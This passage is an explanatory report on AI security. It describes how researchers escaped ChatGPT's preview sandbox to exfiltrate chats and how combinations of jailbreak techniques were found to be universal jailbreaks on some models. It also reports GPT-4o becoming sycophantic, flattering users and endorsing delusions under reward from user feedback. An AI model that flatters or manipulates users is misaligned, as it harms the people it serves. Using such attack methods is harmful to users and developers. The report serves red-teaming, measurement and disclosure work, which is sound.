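Alexey Bukhteyev, a researcher at Check Point, found an indirect way to open a pop-up window from the preview. OpenAI had blocked the direct way, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups. The new window opened outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's restrictions no longer applied. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) lists three possible starting points for an attack: a malicious prompt, a shared chat, or a custom GPT, which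 is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured and shared.

An attacker could use the window to steal messages or to show a fake ChatGPT update that installed malware. The victim had to click a download link to get the malware, but stealing messages could require no click. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* explains that ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop application, opened pop-ups without waiting for the user to act. Chatting with a malicious custom GPT was enough to send the messages to the attacker, and nothing on the screen showed that this was happening.

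OpenAI fixed the flaw, which was in the sandbox rather than the model, on 18 September 2026 by removing the two permissions that had caused it. Check Point repeated its attack, found that it no longer worked, and published the details in November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* notes that OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users did not have to install an update. OpenAI warns on its help page that risk may remain through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", which fairly describes what Check Point found.

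In October, the security company Parameter found another flaw in the preview. If a conversation contained both a preview and an interactive graph, an attacker could run code in the account of anyone who opened a shared link. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) reports that Goyal's team could list a victim's conversations, read one that the victim had never shared, and send its contents to an outside server. The team tested this only on accounts they controlled, and Parameter found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users.

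According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security problems. OpenAI reproduced the flaw, raised its severity rating on 21 October and blocked the attack on 26 October. It paid the researchers $5,000, which the developer Simon Willison thought might be low for a flaw with such serious potential consequences. Part of the fault lay in MathLive, a mathematics component in ChatGPT that did not properly check where incoming messages came from. MathLive's developers released a safer default setting on 31 October, which should also help other products that use the component.

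Outside security researchers found both flaws in the preview, but a developer's own staff can find such bugs too. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* (2026) describes an earlier leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. When Check Point reported it, OpenAI replied that it had already found the problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026).

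The fix for such bugs belongs in the application's code or permissions, and it can be quick. OpenAI fixed the bug Parameter reported eight days after the report. Retesting is also simpler than with a jailbreak, which may work on one try and fail on the next. Check Point could run the same code again and see whether the window still escaped. A successful retest does not rule out other routes, as the second flaw in the preview showed.

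### Failures with no attacker

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, all without being tricked into it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

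The causes lay in reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores a model's answers during this training with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards agreement.

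In its first post explaining the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison called that post "relatively thin" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually, including changes to memory and to how the model used recent data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

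The checks before release missed the problem for several reasons. The model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence because the test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up feedback that had helped cause the problem, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test.

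Experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had told them to look for specifically, even though the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

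OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see the problem clearly from user feedback and its own monitoring. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was fast but left the faulty training in place, while restoring the old model removed it, presumably along with anything the update had improved.

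OpenAI then announced changes to its release checks:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some new versions may first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Announcements of smaller updates include known limitations.

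The first change addresses the mistake most directly, since OpenAI had a warning and overruled it. A test for sycophancy should catch it if it returns, but may miss the next unwanted trait. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests will not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Users will therefore probably continue to find most flaws of this kind, often after many of them have been affected. The lasting fix is to change what the training rewards, while new instructions or an older version of the model can limit the damage in the meantime.

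## How a finding is measured and ranked

OpenAI relied too heavily on favourable numbers for its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Attack success rates can also be misleading. An attack that works once in 2,000 tries can be harmful if someone automates it, while one that works every time may produce nothing an attacker could use. Developers with many findings and limited staff have to work out which ones matter. They can measure how often an attack works and how easily someone could find it, but they also have to judge how much damage it could do.

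### Why the number of tries matters

An attack success rate depends on what testers count as an attempt. Some count every message. Others allow several tries at each test case and count the case as a success if any try works. Gray Swan uses the second method in its tests of hidden instructions, with up to 15 attacks per case.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

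1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who tries once will almost certainly fail. Over 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 39%, and over 10,000 it is more than 99%. A script can send that many messages, so a developer who reports only the 0.05% makes the model sound safer than it is.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the success rate of a single attack. The 2.3% that iAfrica reports for Google's Gemini 4 Argon would mean less than 0.2% for a single attack, and the 94.3% for Nvidia's open model would mean about 17%. Two equally weak models could therefore be reported at 17% and 94% if one company counts single attacks and the other counts repeated attacks.

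Repeated attempts are often not independent. Some requests are much easier to unlock than others, and an average success rate doesn't show this. For example, 100 forbidden requests might have an average success rate of 1%. If each request gets through 1% of the time, an attacker who repeats one of them 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the average is also 1% if one request always gets through and the other 99 never do, and then repeating any of those 99 is useless. A formula that treats attempts as independent overstates the danger in such cases, and understates it when the attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt. Monitoring can reduce the danger, because a developer that notices 50 suspicious requests can close the account before the thousandth.

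A test with no successes is also hard to interpret, since zero out of 20 and zero out of 20,000 both give a rate of 0%. As a rule of thumb, if n independent tries all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit is the success rate p at which n tries would all fail only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value of p close to 3/n.

After 300 tries without a successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. A tester who wants to show that it is below 0.05% needs about 6,000 such tries. The result covers only the kinds of attack in the test, and attackers may find others.

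### Answers that only look harmful

Testers who make thousands of attempts cannot read every answer, so they usually have a language model judge which attacks worked. These judges tend to count an attack as successful if the answer is fluent, detailed and on topic, even if it is wrong. For example, a jailbroken model may write a confident ten-step procedure in which the fourth step is impossible. The model has broken its developer's rules, but the jailbreak is "empty" because the attacker cannot use the answer.

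Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, measured how often judges count answers as successes when they look harmful but contain deliberate mistakes. They used 154 such answers from an earlier study, in which models had chosen to write them instead of refusing. A judge that checks whether an answer is usable should reject all of them. Wu and colleagues tested five existing methods and their own, SEAV, each with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

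| Judging method | Share of the flawed answers counted as successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Plain judge | 57.8% |
| Judge with web search | 57.1% |
| StrongREJECT, an existing scoring method | 95.5% |
| JADES, another existing scoring method | 79.2% |
| JADES with added fact-checking | 81.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

SEAV splits an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant. It then shuffles the steps, works out which ones have to come before others, and checks whether the original order fits. Finally, the judge scores the answer from 0 to 1 for how well someone could follow it, and a score above 0.25 counts as a successful jailbreak.

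SEAV's error rate of 42.2% is 14.9 percentage points lower than that of the best other method, but it is still high for answers that should all have failed. Some of the counted errors may not be real errors, because a model that tries to be wrong can be right by accident, and Wu and colleagues did not check the answers individually.

They also tested whether judges notice steps in an impossible order, using 137 how-to guides from the website wikiHow. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had first accepted, while SEAV changed 61.0%. The judge with web search changed 81.7%, but it also changed 13.3% of its verdicts when the new order was workable, compared with 9.6% for SEAV. The comparison is uneven because the web-search judge had accepted fewer than half of the original guides, but SEAV's advantage on this test is still less clear than its developers suggest.

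Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to samples of answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. On three of the four, SEAV rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the answers. Many published success rates are therefore probably too high as estimates of what an attacker could do with the answers. They may still accurately reflect how often a model fails to refuse, which is what Wei and colleagues measured in 2023. Wu and colleagues want developers to use SEAV alongside tests of refusal, because a model that tries to help with a weapon has failed even if its instructions are wrong.

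Judges can also miss successful attacks. For the leaderboard it published in July 2026, FAR.AI used three automated judges and counted an attack only if all three accepted the answer. One judged how fully the model had complied, another whether it had kept to the request, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it had supplied. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked the results against 600 answers that people had labelled. The judges wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

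The two studies define success differently, so the 2.3% is not directly comparable with the figures in Wu and colleagues' table, though it looks far better than any of them. Red-teamers without specialist knowledge of the subjects labelled FAR.AI's answers. They looked for specific, consistent detail and did not check whether it was true, so a detailed but false answer could count as a successful jailbreak.

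Even a false-positive rate of 2.3% matters when attacks rarely work. If an attack succeeds in 100 of 10,000 tries, a judge with the error rates FAR.AI found will recognise about 76 of the successes and wrongly count about 228 of the 9,900 failures as successes. The measured success rate will be about 3% instead of 1%, and three quarters of the recorded successes will be mistakes. When success rates are this low, someone needs to read the recorded successes before reporting them.

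### What it costs to find an attack

An attack's success rate does not measure how much work it took to find the attack. FAR.AI estimated that work in dollars for four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 could carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it in a story. The others reinforced the request, disguised it or followed up on the model's first answer. The techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to test, so a program assembled 1,000 combinations at random and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

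FAR.AI had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. It first tried every combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. These then had to work on half of 24 new requests. FAR.AI tested the combinations that passed on all 72 requests, where they had to reach its 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The short early rounds meant that FAR.AI did not have to run the full test on every combination that had little chance of passing.

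| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the estimate for Grok 4.5 in cyberattacks alone at only $24. Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that experience mainly helped the expert exploit the same weaknesses more efficiently.

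Timm and colleagues also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, because the search found nothing on those two models. By the 3/n rule, even after 1,000 random attempts all failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Among more than 100 million combinations, that could mean some 300,000 undiscovered universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failed attempts suggest that any that exist would be hard to guess.

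The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which are slower and more expensive but can succeed against well-protected models when non-adaptive ones fail. Because nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, some of the jailbreaks may have given the attacker nothing useful. Earlier research found that jailbreaking could make a model's answers worse, although newer work cited by Timm and colleagues suggests that the effect disappears as models become more capable.

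The judges' mistakes probably made the two weaker models look more robust than they are. If the judges missed 23.6% of successes throughout, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and zero.

### Anthropic's four criteria for severity

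Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that FAR.AI's results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That objection is fair, but FAR.AI had chosen domains in which a reliable jailbreak could be very serious. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and so is not a neutral observer, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers often dispute the severity of what outsiders report. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed scale.

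Anthropic proposed one in the summer of 2026, after a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 had led the US government to restrict access to the model. The company argued that developers had no common way to decide which findings were urgent, and governments had none to decide when to act. Its draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The score is lower if an expert has to pick out the few useful answers from many bad ones.
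- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work can score zero.

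The scores add up to a level from 0, which Anthropic calls informational, to 4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to stop the jailbreak. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to attack a power grid, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity.

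Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging program that many companies used. In December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero, even though the model would have done the same thing.

This approach makes a jailbreak's rating depend partly on other companies' safeguards. If an attacker can get equally good help from a poorly protected model, jailbreaking a well-protected one adds little risk, so the rating falls. This is reasonable for estimating additional risk, but it means a careless developer can lower the ratings of flaws in everyone else's models. Those ratings should rise again if that developer improves its safeguards.

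### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware calls it strikingly similar to the draft from Anthropic, one of the Forum's founding members. Like the draft, it covers cyberattacks, and a jailbreak's rating depends on what attackers can already do. The Forum renamed three of the criteria, changing breadth to capability scope, ease of weaponisation to ease of deployment, and discoverability to ease of discovery.

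The scoring changed more. Each criterion gets a score from zero to three, whereas Anthropic's scale for capability gain went up to four. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two ease criteria measure likelihood. Adding the severity and likelihood scores gives a final rating from low to critical.

The Forum also gave capability gain more weight by having it set both a minimum and a maximum for the rating. In Anthropic's draft, any capability score above zero was simply added to the three other scores. Anthropic reserved the top capability score for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses the results. The Forum gives it when the jailbroken model is about as capable as the same model without safeguards. A developer can test this directly, but outsiders rarely have access to the model without safeguards.

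In a hypothetical finding, a tester gets a model to discover security flaws in one make of office router. No other available tool can find these flaws, and the jailbroken model finds them as well as it would without safeguards. However, the technique does not work on any other product, and an expert has to guide the model throughout. The tester spent several weeks developing the technique but needed no special access or unusual computing power.

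| Criterion | What a zero means | What a three means | Score for the router finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 3 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automated attack | 0 |
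| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 1 |

The last score is a matter of judgement because the finding falls between the two descriptions. The total is only 4 out of 12, but the 3 for capability gain should keep the final rating above the lowest level.

The scores can change without any change to the model. If the tester published the technique, ease of discovery would rise to three. If a freely available model could find the same flaws, capability gain would fall to zero, and the other scores would no longer matter. The Forum still expects developers to deal with jailbreaks with a zero through their usual policies and security ratings.

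0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for flaws in AI models, gives more weight to how many products a technique affects. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of the score on the share of companies affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the range of subjects and 30% on the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects three out of five companies and seven out of ten models, works on two out of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. If the router technique worked on only one of those ten models, it would score about 3 with answers of the same quality.

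0DIN's formula does not include capability gain, so a technique that gets common knowledge out of every model can score highly. But it does include whether a technique works on several companies' models, which the Forum's criteria leave out. Fixing one of those models leaves the others exposed, so the finder has more people to warn.

The Frontier Model Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 of the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it until then. The six member companies it lists do not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests, so the framework will become a common scale only if companies outside the Forum adopt it too.

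## How findings reach the developer

In software security, the established way to get a finding to someone who can fix the flaw is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company responsible, gives it a limited time to fix it, typically a few months, and then publishes. Keeping the report private helps prevent criminals from learning about the flaw while users are still exposed, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry.

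Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers combined two flaws in July 2026 to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They reported this through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, and about 14 hours later OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part. The other flaw was in a forum run on software from the company Discourse. Discourse received a separate report, had a fix ready by the following Monday and published instructions for its other customers. Hacktron released the full account about two months after the discovery.

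If a flaw affects dozens of companies, the finder can ask a coordinator to contact them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. It receives reports, arranges fixes with the affected companies and publishes advisories once the fixes are out.

### Where jailbreaks do not fit

With ordinary software, a report can often point to the faulty line of code or the wrong setting. CSET points out that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so their flaws are often harder to pinpoint, even though they can be easy to exploit. A developer who receives a jailbreak report still has to work out which other prompts would do the same thing.

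Researchers may also be unsure who should get the report. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", because the same technique may work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors. A researcher who tells only one company may therefore leave the others exposed.

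Deadlines are harder to set, too. Google warns in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", according to Piao, Li and Woods (2025) in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the research programme MATS, reply in an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks with only a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a developer might block a reported technique within days but never block all jailbreaks. A deadline makes sense for blocking a reported technique, provided that the finder and the developer agree on how rarely the technique must work before the flaw counts as fixed.

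An advisory about ordinary software often tells customers to install an update, but people who use a model on its developer's servers have nothing to install. If the developer's fix is incomplete, a published jailbreak prompt may need only small changes to work again.

Coordinated disclosure has worked for at least one flaw in a model. WIRED reports that researchers got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to reveal snippets of personal information from its training data, then worked with the company to make sure it had fixed the problem before they announced it. They were dealing with only one company, and with a behaviour it could recognise.

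### The British advice

In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, considered how to adapt disclosure in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. They use the term "safeguard bypass" and suggest principles for bounty and disclosure programmes. Professional Security reports that the advice draws partly on UK AISI's experience of helping to run and judge a Gray Swan contest.

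The two bodies broadly welcome such programmes, but they say a developer should first have good basic security, and should look for weaknesses itself and deal with them before inviting the public. It should also clearly define what counts as a success and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* also cites their warning that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

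The hardest questions were left open, including how to fix reported weaknesses, how to handle attacks that transfer between models and how public a programme should be. Another question was how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used.

### What bug bounties accept, pay and keep secret

Piao and his co-authors examined the policies of 264 companies that make AI products and found that 40% had a bug bounty programme. Another 16% had a formal programme that accepted reports without paying, 8% offered little more than a contact address, and 36% had no public channel at all. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws specifically. The number that accepted or excluded a flaw depended heavily on its type:

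| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property. Another reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. This is reasonable when a jailbreak produces a rude poem, but a jailbreak that helps the user build a weapon could harm other people.

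Only 33 bounty programmes published rewards for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same scale as for other bugs, nine generally paid more and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for other bugs.

Piao and colleagues collected these policies by August 2025. A year later, Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. It is unclear whether participants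 may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic offers much more open terms for reporting jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks. After the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic launched a programme for such jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. This is close to traditional coordinated disclosure, but the programme covers only one model and one kind of harm, and it doesn't pay for reports.

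0DIN, by contrast, lets paying customers read reports hundreds of days before the public can, which gives them time to protect their own products. When 92 of its reports were public, another 767 were hidden, according to 0DIN's *Public Disclosures*.

### The case that jailbreak reporting is broken

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He wrote to the address the company gives for problems with its models and included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

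He and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither tool let them explain the technique that produced the answer, and neither guaranteed a response.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because they fear lawsuits. If a jailbreak later contributed to an attack, a record of the warning could help the victims show negligence. The motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence. They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and look better if they give low grades. Researchers benefit from higher grades, which can bring them more money and attention. An independent judge would therefore be useful to both sides.

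They want developers to make four changes now:

- NDAs should protect prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected companies.
- Developers should publish their severity criteria, ideally with appeals to an independent expert.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
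- Companies should regularly share data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, as a longer-term step. It would grade each jailbreak and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, then keep the jailbreak secret for a limited period while the companies fixed it. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish the finding and would pay the reward from a fund the companies supply. It would also publish how long each model's fixes took.

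A clearinghouse would save researchers from having to find the right person at every company, and the published figures would put pressure on slow companies. But it would hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need excellent security. It would also depend on the cooperation of companies that currently don't answer researchers' emails.

### One report for many companies

FLARE-AI is an early attempt to build part of this system. Longpre and his co-authors compared 12 existing ways of reporting AI flaws, whose forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the exact version of a model and how the user had reached it, for example through a website or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

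Anyone can use FLARE-AI to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the form does not accept reports involving it and directs the person to the proper authorities. Other reports have six required fields and up to 30 in all, depending on the earlier answers.

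FLARE-AI then suggests recipients, such as developers, databases of AI incidents and CERT/CC, and the reporter chooses among them. The report is in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. Reporters can also download it and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy. Staff from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped develop the system, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

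When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, as its developers acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). They estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, so FLARE-AI could save considerable time. They have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster, and it cannot make a company reply.

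### Pliny's jailbreaks

An anonymous researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator is well known for publishing jailbreaks. He started publishing them after several companies ignored his private warnings, according to a TIME profile cited in Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). He has worked with OpenAI on its safeguards and runs an online community of more than 20,000 people who develop jailbreaks together.

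In June 2026, less than two days after Claude Fable 5 came out, Pliny claimed on X that he had got past its safeguards. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that his post did not demonstrate this. In its view, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Many researchers use a broader definition, and the two sides had no agreed third party to settle the dispute. The same problem arose when the US government restricted Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic said at the time that nobody had told it about a worrying jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

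In July Pliny reportedly said that he was withholding a universal jailbreak, and it is unclear what became of it. Nobody else could check or fix it while he withheld it. His options for reporting it would depend on what it unlocked and in which model. If it got Fable 5 to produce cyberattacks, he could use Anthropic's HackerOne programme and publish later. If it produced instructions for chemical weapons, he could apply to a bounty programme and agree to stay silent. If it worked on Grok, he could report it by email. A universal jailbreak might do all three, so more than one of these routes could apply.

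### Legal protection and legal duties

Researchers who test models without an invitation can get into legal trouble. Many companies' disclosure policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Piao and his co-authors found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of those that do not. But getting a model to produce forbidden answers breaks the developer's terms of use, and a safe harbour may not apply if the policy excludes jailbreaks. Even the report for which OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 included an attack on the forum, which OpenAI's programme had excluded. OpenAI later stressed that the payment did not cover that attack.

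A company's promise also cannot bind a prosecutor or another company. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called on developers to adopt a new standard of protection for independent testers. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) asked the British government for "robust protections for good-faith researchers". According to *Policy Pulse*, by September a clause was under consideration to reform the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which criminalises unauthorised access to computers. In the United States, researchers also rely on exemptions from a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks, and these exemptions need regular renewal. Publishing is also risky. *Policy Pulse* reported in July that a US federal judge had ordered the deletion of published research on attacking iPhones because it contained trade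 secrets.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the European Commission to impose fines from August 2026. Article 73 has separate rules on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

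Under the Act, a serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it would not normally count as one. FLARE-AI does not fill this gap, because it does not format reports for regulators.

### Publishing or keeping quiet

People who favour publication argue that companies fix flaws faster when outsiders are watching. Publication also lets governments and business customers judge the risk, and lets other developers check their own models. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with no end date prevents these benefits even after the flaw is fixed. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Strict terms can also lead researchers to refuse to take part, or to publish everything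 in frustration.

The argument for secrecy is strongest while a jailbreak still works. Anyone can paste in a published prompt, whereas a software flaw may take skill to exploit. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI systems for help designing explosives and planning attacks. Publishing can also endanger users of a model that the researcher never tested. The developer of a downloadable model cannot force people to install a safer version.

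These arguments support keeping working prompts secret even after disclosing that a jailbreak exists. FAR.AI took this approach with its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues sent a full report before publication to let the developers correct mistakes and improve their safeguards, then removed operational details from the public version. Governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the full text, but they must state how they intend to use it.

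## Training models against automated attackers

Developers who learn of a working attack can block it, and they can also use it to train the model. This is called adversarial training, and researchers first applied it to small image classifiers. With language models, developers can write a good response to each attack for the model to imitate, or they can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's own good responses. Reinforcement learning requires only the attack and a way to score the response, so a red-teamer's report can become training data with little extra work.

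### Why attacks found by people are not enough

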